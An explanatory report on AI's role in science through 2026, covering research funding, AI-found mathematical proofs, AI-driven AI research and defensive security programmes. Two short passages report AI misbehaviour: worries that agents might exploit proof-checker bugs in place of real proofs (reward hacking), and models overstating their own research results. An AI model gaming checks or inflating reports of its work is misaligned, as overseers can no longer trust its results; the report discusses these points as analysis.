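AlphaFold2's effects on research are unusually easy to study, partly because Google DeepMind published answers to one well-defined question all at once and for free. Chatbots spread gradually and help with many tasks, so nobody can sort research topics into those they affect and those they don't. Their effects on the direction of research could be larger than AlphaFold2's and still be much harder to detect.

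Other fields may also lack a second source of information like the evolutionary records that let AlphaFold2 make predictions far from its training examples. Those records covered proteins whose structures nobody had solved. A frailty nutrition model trained on sixty old trials would have no similar record of untested diets. Its predictions would probably be most reliable for diets close to those in the trials, and by Sun and colleagues' reasoning, it could lead nutritionists back to familiar ideas.

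None of the four studies tests whether aiming AI at protein folding was a good decision. They compare research before and after AlphaFold's release, or scientists who used the tool with those who didn't. To judge the decision, researchers would have to compare AlphaFold's results with what the same money and talent could have achieved elsewhere, for example in predicting whether a chemical is toxic. The natural experiment can't provide that comparison because it began after Google DeepMind had chosen proteins.

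The benefits to patients also remain unknown. At the usual pace of drug development, drugs that began with a predicted structure from 2021 would arrive between 2031 and 2036. Even then, researchers would have to estimate which of them biologists would have found without AlphaFold2.

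## Where the money for AI in science goes

AlphaFold exists because one company decided to spend its own money on protein research. Governments, investors and charities make similar decisions, and their budgets and grant calls show which fields they chose. One government example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

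### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The US Department of Energy leads the programme. It is building a platform that gives researchers AI models, supercomputers and federal datasets, and it is funding teams to work on the 26 problems described in its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. For nuclear power, the department wants AI to help companies build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For nuclear cleanup, it wants to train a model on over 30 years of records from its waste plants, so that engineers can predict how a process that works in a laboratory will behave at full scale. The department puts its cleanup liability at $540 billion over eight decades.

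The main call for proposals offered $293,760,000, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*. The department's Office of Science took part along with its offices for nuclear energy, electricity, environmental cleanup, critical minerals, and hydrocarbons and geothermal energy. None of these offices works mainly on medicine. Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission* lists 21 topics and roughly 99 narrower focus areas in the call.

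The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications for Genesis Mission projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). In July 2026 the department selected 278, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

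One project, far larger than the rest, will receive $60 million over three years to speed up the construction of nuclear facilities and make them cheaper to run. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that this is about a fifth of the money for all 278 projects. If the total was close to the $294 million in the call, the other 277 projects share about $234 million, an average of about $840,000 each. Counting projects by field would therefore badly understate how much of the money goes to nuclear energy.

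In October the Department of Energy added 12 large awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller ones. According to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the large awards include a simulation of a fusion device, calculations in particle physics, the mapping of underground heat and the design of microchips for extreme conditions. At least two are in biology. One, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size so that developers can train models on it. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank in a similar way, but the stated goals here are resilient crops and useful microbes rather than medicines.

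### How the sponsor shaped the list

The 26 problems follow from the Department of Energy's duties to support energy research and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds that the department took most of the problems from research already under way at its 17 national laboratories. For example, the reactor problem builds on computer models at Idaho National Laboratory, and the electricity grid problem on simulations at a laboratory in Colorado.

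The department's own document supports this. Each problem comes with a "justification", which usually lists the laboratories, instruments and data that the department already has. This is a sensible way to find projects that can start quickly, but it favours fields the department has already invested in. The department did not first identify the most important problems in all of science and then look for laboratories to solve them.

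In July 2026 the programme expanded to include other agencies, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 18 challenges for the expanded programme. The table sorts the challenges from both lists by the main subject of their titles, or of the descriptions below them where the titles are unclear. Each challenge appears once.

| Subject | Department of Energy's 26 | White House's 18 |
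|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, weapons and nuclear materials, including fusion | 11 | 3 |
| Health and biology | 1 | 7 |
| Computing and quantum technology | 4 | 2 |
| Other energy and natural resources | 4 | 2 |
| Materials science and automated laboratories | 2 | 2 |
| Manufacturing, buildings and infrastructure | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and space | 2 | 1 |

Nine of the department's titles contain the word "nuclear". The other two in the first row are about fusion and materials for "strategic deterrence", which means nuclear weapons. A stricter rule would move some challenges between rows, but the first list would contain little medicine under any reasonable rule. The one biology challenge in that list is mainly about biofuels, chemicals and other industrial products.

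Health and biology rose from one of 26 challenges to seven of 18 within the same programme and under the same president. AI improved over those months, but not in a way that could explain the change. The new entries came with new sponsors. The Department of Health and Human Services added chronic disease and childhood cancer, and the Department of Veterans Affairs added the early detection of disease from its patients' records. Seven of the energy department's challenges kept the same or nearly the same title.

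A researcher in frailty nutrition would have found nothing to apply for in the first list, but the second has two relevant challenges. The chronic disease challenge will use health surveys that follow people for years. Some of these surveys could link diet to later falls. The veterans' challenge is meant to direct patients to preventive care before a crisis. Neither would pay for the two-year trial, but both could help nutritionists choose which diet to test in it.

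The White House list may be incomplete, since the announcement introduces it with the word "include", and officials writing for the public have good reason to mention childhood cancer before metal castings for weapons. Money gives a different picture. AIP and the trade news site GovConWire report these amounts for four agencies:

| Agency | Amount | Purpose or period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026, the rest for 2027 |
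| National Science Foundation | About $560 million | $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, the rest for data |
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | Research awards |
| NASA | Over $100 million | The next few years |

These amounts add up to about $2.4 billion, a little under half of the announced $5 billion. The Department of Defense accounts for more than 60% of that $2.4 billion, though some of its share will pay for defence against biological threats rather than weapons. A reader who knew only the 18 titles would probably guess that health received the most money.

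### Twenty-six goals or one?

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but argues that it has too many goals. Officials often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which IFP notes had one goal. IFP wants the department to choose a handful of problems, set a numerical target for each, and decide whether to prioritize those problems or the general platform. Reactor costs already have a target, but the challenge on buildings aims for lower costs and shorter construction times without saying by how much, so nobody could later show that it had failed.

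IFP would keep the problems where government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and coordinating the electricity grid. It would be more selective where companies are moving fast. For instance, national laboratories pioneered automated laboratories for materials science, but start-ups such as Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have since raised large sums to build their own.

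The department would find it hard to follow this advice. Each laboratory works on a different part of the department's mission, so a shorter list would favor some laboratories over others, and members of Congress defend the ones in their states. IFP expects this resistance and suggests letting every laboratory compete for the chosen problems. The list may run to 26 partly because the department needs political support, in which case the choice of fields reflects where the laboratories are as well as what they are good at.

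There is also a scientific case for funding many fields, because if nobody knows which ones AI will help most, a funder can learn by trying them cheaply. The department's two-phase design allows for this. Teams with small first-phase awards can apply by December 17, 2026 for second-phase awards, which normally range from $6 million to $15 million over three years. The design will work only if the department judges first-phase projects by how much AI sped up the research. If it judges them by how well they fit the existing laboratories, the second phase will give more money to the same list of fields.

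Since July, the White House has gone against IFP by adding problems instead of removing them. By AIP's count, the programme now involves 20 agencies.

### New money or old?

A new programme changes the direction of science more if it takes money from other fields than if it adds to the total. IFP reports that most of the energy department's money for Genesis comes from its regular annual budget, and that some of it supports work the Office of Science was already funding. In 2025, Congress separately provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

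When the department announced separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology, the journalist Cho reported a worry that the department would take them out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He also said that the programme is "limited by funding" and needs additional investment from Congress (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

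Both sides could be partly right, because "regular budget" covers two situations. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on reactor simulations and $10 million on measuring clouds. If the department starts calling the simulations a Genesis project, the Genesis Mission grows by $10 million on paper, but no scientist's work changes. If the department also moves $4 million from clouds to simulations, it is diverting money from other research. The totals for the Genesis Mission look similar either way, so settling the dispute requires checking the budgets of the other programmes. The amounts so far are also modest. The $294 million call equals about 3.6% of one year's budget for the Office of Science, and the projects can run for up to three years.

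The fiscal 2027 budget request is clearer evidence of a change of direction. AIP reports that the administration's deepest proposed cut within the Office of Science, both in dollars and as a percentage, was to biological and environmental research. The department would stop funding research on atmospheric systems, cut Earth and environmental modelling by 76%, and focus the remaining activities on AI and the Genesis Mission. It would also close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility and end most of its management of environmental data.

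Those cuts could make AI less useful in the long run. AI research on the Earth relies on data from governments and universities. A department that funds AI climate models while closing the instruments that supply their data is relying on past investment without renewing it. AIP reports that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, made a broader version of this argument. She welcomed the Genesis Mission but warned that cancelling grants and dismissing scientists would weaken it.

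Government science as a whole shows the same pattern. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. For example, if a budget of 100 falls to 95 while spending on AI for science rises from 2 to 4, everything else falls from 98 to 91. Fields that AI can't yet help would then lose money from both the general cut and the shift toward AI. IFP warns the department that some of these fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs.

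### Pledges and payments

Stan's summary of the July announcement describes the agencies as pledging $5 billion and "funding" the 278 projects, which could suggest that the projects will get the $5 billion. The funding call behind them was worth about 6% of that. Requests, pledges and awards are easy to confuse throughout this subject because officials announce them in much the same language.

| Amount | What it is | Status by late November 2026 |
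|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | White House request for an AI and quantum office at the energy department, fiscal 2027 | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| $467.8 million | Senate committee's proposed ceiling for Genesis work at the department, fiscal 2027 | Draft, not law |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by federal agencies, including data and research facilities | Partly dependent on future budgets |
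| $2.5 billion | Commitments by companies | Computing, access to models and similar help |
| About $294 million | Energy department's call for proposals | 278 projects selected in July, subject to negotiation |
| $159 million | Twelve large projects | Awards announced in October |
| $320 million | Building the shared platform | Awarded before July |

None of these figures is money spent. Even for the July selections, the department warned that it could cancel negotiations and withdraw an offer for any reason. Wilkinson reports that Congress had not passed any fiscal 2027 money for the Genesis Mission by November 23, and that the department was operating at the previous year's funding level under a temporary measure that expires on December 11. The Department of Defense's $1.3 billion for 2027, one of the largest parts of the $5 billion, also belongs to a budget year that had only just begun.

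The lower rows are therefore the best evidence of what the programme favours. They show heavy support for nuclear energy and general computing infrastructure, and only a little for biology. The health challenges are mostly in the upper rows, so it is too early to count them as a change in what the government funds.

### Britain and China

The British government's AI for science strategy of November 2025 has five priorities: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Two of the five concern biology or medicine, a much larger share than in the energy department's list. The ministry behind the strategy is responsible for science in general and doesn't run a nuclear weapons programme, which fits the idea that a sponsor's duties shape its list.

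China's State Council put science and technology first among the areas in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The plan covers basic discovery and engineering, and also calls for new research methods in philosophy and the social sciences, fields that neither American list mentions. Social scientists were also missing from the main science benchmarks. China's plan suggests that governments leave these subjects out by choice, since AI can read interviews and court records as easily as chemistry papers.

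All three governments are interested in materials and energy, perhaps because they all hope for an industrial advantage. But a plan's priorities are weaker evidence of where the money goes than a budget is, because a ministry can name social science as a priority and still spend nearly everything on chips.

### What companies and investors fund

Private money follows expected profit, as the theory of directed technical change predicts, and in science that mostly means medicines. In a 2026 study of 1,679 AI-related venture capital deals, 38%, or about 640, were in drug discovery. That share depends on which industries the study included, and counting deals gives a $2 million investment the same weight as a $600 million one. But large individual investments have also gone to drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on proteins, raised $600 million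 in 2025.

Investors have begun to fund the physical sciences too. Periodic Labs started in 2025 with $300 million, slightly more than the energy department offered to all the teams in its Genesis funding call. A government that spreads a similar sum over 278 projects can't outspend such a company on any one problem, but it can fund things the company would not share, such as an open database or the results of failed experiments.

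AI developers don't publish how much they spend on science compared with coding or AI research. Anthropic reportedly considered spending $1 billion or more in a year on training environments. Google is contributing $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of a model, to the Genesis Mission, according to AIP. These are different companies and different kinds of spending, so the ratio means little, but the figures suggest that gifts to science are small next to what the industry spends on improving its products.

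Companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion, which Wilkinson describes as computing, access to models, tokens and similar help. A layout theorist could turn $100,000 of tokens directly into results by running thousands of searches. A nutritionist could use them to read old trials and plan a new one, but not to pay nurses or recruit volunteers. Such donations therefore favour fields whose work already happens on computers, even when the donor has no preference between fields.

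The dollar value of donated tokens is also uncertain. If a company prices its tokens at $40 million but can supply them for $10 million using idle machines, researchers receive something useful, but the donation costs the company much less than $40 million. A funder comparing this with a cash grant should ask what researchers would have bought with the cash.

### Philanthropy and the burden of disease

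The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest philanthropic promise in this area. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the risks of AI. It planned to start the health work with open datasets and funding for scientists, which would both address shortages that the Genesis Mission mostly leaves to other agencies.

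The announcement did not include a timetable or say how the money would be split between the two purposes. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so the value of the promise depends partly on how well the company does. If the foundation spent the money evenly over ten years, it would provide $2.5 billion a year, which is more than eight times the Genesis call but only about 5% of what the US National Institutes of Health spends annually. Its influence would come from concentrating on work that larger funders neglect, such as combining incompatible trial records.

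One way to judge such choices is to compare spending with the burden of disease. Gillum and colleagues (2011) compared the National Institutes of Health's spending on 29 conditions with the healthy years Americans lose to each. Burden explained only about a third of the variation in spending. AIDS and diabetes were among the conditions with the most funding relative to their burden, while depression, injuries and chronic lung disease had the least. Falls among older people count as injuries, so research on frailty nutrition was probably underfunded relative to its burden long before AI.

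The comparison is old and covers all health research, not just projects with AI. It also can't show that the spending was wrong, because a dollar may achieve more against a disease that does less harm overall. Childhood cancer, one of the White House's 18 challenges, causes far fewer deaths than heart disease. But it consists of hundreds of rare subtypes, each with few patients, so a model trained on data from all of them might find patterns that no single hospital could. To defend the choice on those grounds, officials would have to estimate how many healthy years the model could save for its cost and do the same for the diseases they didn't choose.

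## Mathematics, AI research and laboratory science compared in 2026

In 2026, a few companies' models worked on mathematics, AI research and laboratory science. The results are better evidence of how fast these fields advanced than funding records, which only show which fields people chose to back. Mathematicians got answers to some of their most famous questions. AI research also sped up, although agents working alone did poorly at inventing new methods. People could design a drug with AI in months but still needed years to test it.

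### Fluids, grids and prime numbers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down in this way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model that was not available to the public.

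Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. The agents finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI also had the agents work on every other open Millennium problem and a few others, for a total of 300 billion tokens. Willison calculates that the total would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, so the share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

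OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily, and outlines their Navier–Stokes strategy. They first calculated an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

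If each repetition is half as large and twice as fast as the last, it takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, infinitely many repetitions take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33 seconds, and by then the speed has grown without bound.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations have shortcuts. Take a square grid of numbers, choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, and multiply them. The *permanent* is the sum of these products over all choices. The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products, yet a computer can find its determinant in about 5,000 steps. This is possible because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged and can turn most of the numbers in the grid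 into zeros.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no such shortcut, and both proofs show that he was right. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of rows, m. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), mathematicians had previously proved only that the number of operations grows at least as fast as m² log m. Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long and its Lean version has 73,000 lines, while OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000.

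张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that two AI companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Anthropic's model Claude wrote its own paper and Lean code. The more famous P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks that settling it will take new methods.

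The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns prime numbers. About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating that number is off by no more than about 1.1 million, and it implies a similar limit on the error for ranges with far too many primes to count. Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean.

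This proof took much longer than 88 hours. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude, guided by Alpöge's expertise. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI released hundreds of smaller results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

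Few people expected the Riemann proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### What the proof checker added

A person writing a proof for Lean states every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about. If someone defined "even" to mean "equal to 2", Lean would accept a proof that every even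 number is prime.

Checking the Riemann proof therefore involved more than running a program. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement, and several programs written in different languages then checked the exported proof. These checks took about a day.

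*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and how people then found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be a clear case of reward hacking. Breitner has seen no agent do this unless asked to. He wrote one of the two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

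People cannot read the Riemann proof nearly as fast as computers checked it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts a written version at about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need more than three years. It would take less time if most of the pages are unnecessary, as Alpöge suspects.

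This matters because mathematicians want reusable ideas as well as true statements. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an answer produced mainly by AI could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Mathematics therefore also has a slow step, which is for specialists to understand new results. If a result counts as finished only when they do, the field sped up much less in 2026 than the announcement dates suggest.

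### AI working on AI research

AI research resembles mathematics in several ways. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, a program can check whether a new training method works, and AI companies want faster progress in it more than in almost any other field. However, direct tests in 2026 produced disappointing results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from people. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested had not seen the paper that introduced it. After running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain in score and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models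 came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because people chose the human technique for having worked, and most human ideas for training methods presumably don't. A fairer standard would be the average result of several research teams given the same question and budget. The comparison also covers only one technique, which is a very small sample of AI research.

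Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The number of cases is again tiny, but in both tests the agents failed despite having little trouble running experiments.

Models show a similar weakness in ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning a project, against the standard it expects of its employees. The best models scored 65% in October. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt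 and miss the main findings.

These results seem to clash with a November report on research at Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this already crosses the threshold Anthropic set for "dramatically accelerated progress".

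Both sets of findings can be right. By the bottleneck formula, AI that did half of the work almost instantly would double a laboratory's speed, even if people still supplied every new idea. If AI accounts for a little more than half of the acceleration METR found, it would be making progress about 1.5 times as fast. That requires AI to take over only a third of the work, and engineering could easily make up a third. METR's estimate also relies on an index of benchmark scores, which may rise faster than the models' usefulness because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

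### Drugs and experiments

Chemists used to look for medicines by screening existing molecules, but with AI they can now design antibiotics that appear in no chemical library, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI’s Role in Scientific Discovery*. Automated laboratories can also run some cycles of hypothesis and experiment with little human help. But a designed molecule is closer to a conjecture than to a proof, because nobody knows whether it is safe and effective until people have taken it.

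Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long it takes to test an AI-designed drug in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months, by February 2021. The results of a trial in patients came out more than four years later, in June 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, by Xu, Ren and colleagues. Over 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.3. Only 18 of the trial's 71 patients took that dose, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

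The patients took the drug for three months, but 52 months passed between choosing the molecule and publishing the results. Animal studies, safety tests in volunteers, permissions and recruitment all come before or alongside such a trial. If AI had done the first 18 months of work instantly, the total would have fallen from 70 months to 52, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A drug normally needs at least one more trial after a mid-stage trial like this.

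A survey suggests that scientists in general now have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

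If a laboratory's researchers think of 12 hypotheses a year and can test 10, their backlog grows by two a year. If AI helps them think of 20 while testing capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 10 a year. Codreanu and colleagues similarly conclude that making early stages easier moves the bottleneck to later ones such as testing.

The survey can't show that AI caused the growth, because backlogs may already have been growing and people are poor judges of time saved. Two of the three organizations also sell or develop AI. A laboratory with a larger backlog may still learn more from the same number of experiments if AI also helps it choose the 10 best hypotheses out of 20. The seven hours saved are modest. A scientist working 45 hours a week who spent them all on more of the same work would get about 18% more done.

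### Why mathematics moved first

AI research is a useful test of explanations for mathematics' lead, because it shares some of mathematics' advantages and lacks others.

| Possible cause | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory and clinical science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | A program can check an entire proof | A program can score a model, though scores vary between runs | Usually requires an experiment |
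| No physical delay | Checking takes hours or days | Experiments need costly computing | Experiments can take months or years |
| Abundant text | Papers usually contain the whole argument | Many papers and much code, but companies keep some methods secret | Many papers, often without the raw data |
| Developers' choice | Prestige | Faster progress on their own products | Profit, mainly from medicines |

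Automatic checking is the most popular explanation, and it fits Wei's rule that AI learns best what people can verify. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research.

The order of events in September complicates this account. OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof first and then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, so a formal check of the whole proof can't have guided the search. Checking could still have helped earlier, by providing rewards during training. It certainly helped afterwards, because without Lean hardly anyone would have accepted a 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

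The kind of check also seems to matter. When an agent tries a new training method, a higher score may come from luck or better settings rather than from the method itself, and the agent can describe a small gain as a breakthrough. Lean would reject a proof with a gap. This could explain why AI research lags behind mathematics even though both have automatic scores.

Mathematics is ahead of medicine because its research involves no physical delay. Greater intelligence could not have shortened the 12 weeks of treatment that Insilico had to observe. Physical delay explains much less of the difference between mathematics and AI research, where an experiment can finish in hours. Philosophy would be a further test, since it has no laboratories and plenty of text, but using it would require philosophers to agree on what counts as an answer.

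Published text clearly helped in mathematics. Tao writes that the Riemann proof appears to use the full power of modern work in several branches of number theory and geometry, more than most specialists could master. The results on fluid equations that Alpöge and Buckmaster released in September also built on published work. Tao (2026) explains that they extended two other mathematicians' method of building a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid waves to an existing flow. But biologists have published far more papers than mathematicians, so the amount of text can't be decisive. Its completeness may matter more. A reader can reconstruct a theorem from a good mathematics paper, whereas a paper on diet and falls usually leaves out the individual volunteers' records. Renaissance Philanthropy similarly sees the main constraint shifting from models to data, with successes clustering where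 data are clean and verifiable.

Developers' choices best explain which mathematical problems were solved, and when. OpenAI started its run on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. By then, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on fluid equations for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's products. Buckmaster objected that the company began only after news of their work had reached it. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, though it can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, the company knew from the rumours that a solution might be within reach, so 88 hours is probably a poor guide to how long an unprompted discovery would take.

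The Navier–Stokes question is famous and has a prize attached, which made it a good way to show what a new model could do. Practical need had little to do with the choice. Tao notes that engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and can't do, and that an answer to the question would not radically change those simulations.

This choice also makes mathematics look further ahead than it may be. The Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents and an unreleased model, while the tests of AI research used older public models and budgets of thousands of dollars. Companies announce the problems their agents solve, and OpenAI's September run produced a solution to one of the six Millennium problems then open. Yudkowsky points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance, which is a fair reply to the suspicion that AI solves only easy problems.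 A better comparison would choose a set of open problems in each field beforehand, use the same model and a budget of $15 million for each set, and publish every failure.

A company could switch within days to showcasing its AI on different problems, but changing what AI can learn from and be tested on would take longer. Funders could pay trial groups to share anonymized records and keep some results hidden as test questions, as the organizers of CASP did for proteins. Nutritionists could then score predictions, although a model that predicted old trials well could still be wrong about a new diet. Money for robots or more recruiting clinics can also shorten some physical delays, but researchers studying aging would still have to wait for participants to age.

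A better choice of mathematics problems could also help the slow sciences directly. Suppose agents working on the statistics of clinical trials found a design that needed half as many volunteers. Recruitment for the frailty study would then take about six months instead of twelve. With faster desk work as well, the whole study would take 30.5 months instead of 45, and 24 of those months would still be follow-up.

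## What defensive AI programmes have done so far

Several funders and AI companies have started programmes that use AI for defence. Most of their results are in computer security, where software can check at least part of the work. Smaller efforts cover biological defence and *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Faster defensive work makes people safer only if the defence is in place before the attack (the timing condition), so counting discoveries isn't enough to show that a programme has made people safer.

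### Paying for repairs

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Competitors built systems that automatically find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2024). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for their models, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

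The scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a repair and up to two for proving that a flaw existed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for finding flaws, close to the 80 earned by the winner, Team Atlanta. But a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's system for submitting repairs held it to 14 points for those, compared with Team Atlanta's 171, and it finished sixth of seven.

In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* counts 63 planted flaws, which gives success rates of 86% and 68%. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* count 70, which gives 77% and 61%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for real flaws.

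DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, but a task could be as small as judging whether someone else's bug report was right. According to the slides, total spending on computing and models was $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs (43 of planted flaws and 11 of real ones), excluding engineers' pay. A single team would have spent less, since the seven teams often worked on the same flaws.

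The most thorough assessment comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, though several of them had competed. In their tests, fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of 63 flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed, mostly because language models could work out what the code was doing. Reliability mattered as much as skill, as Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working.

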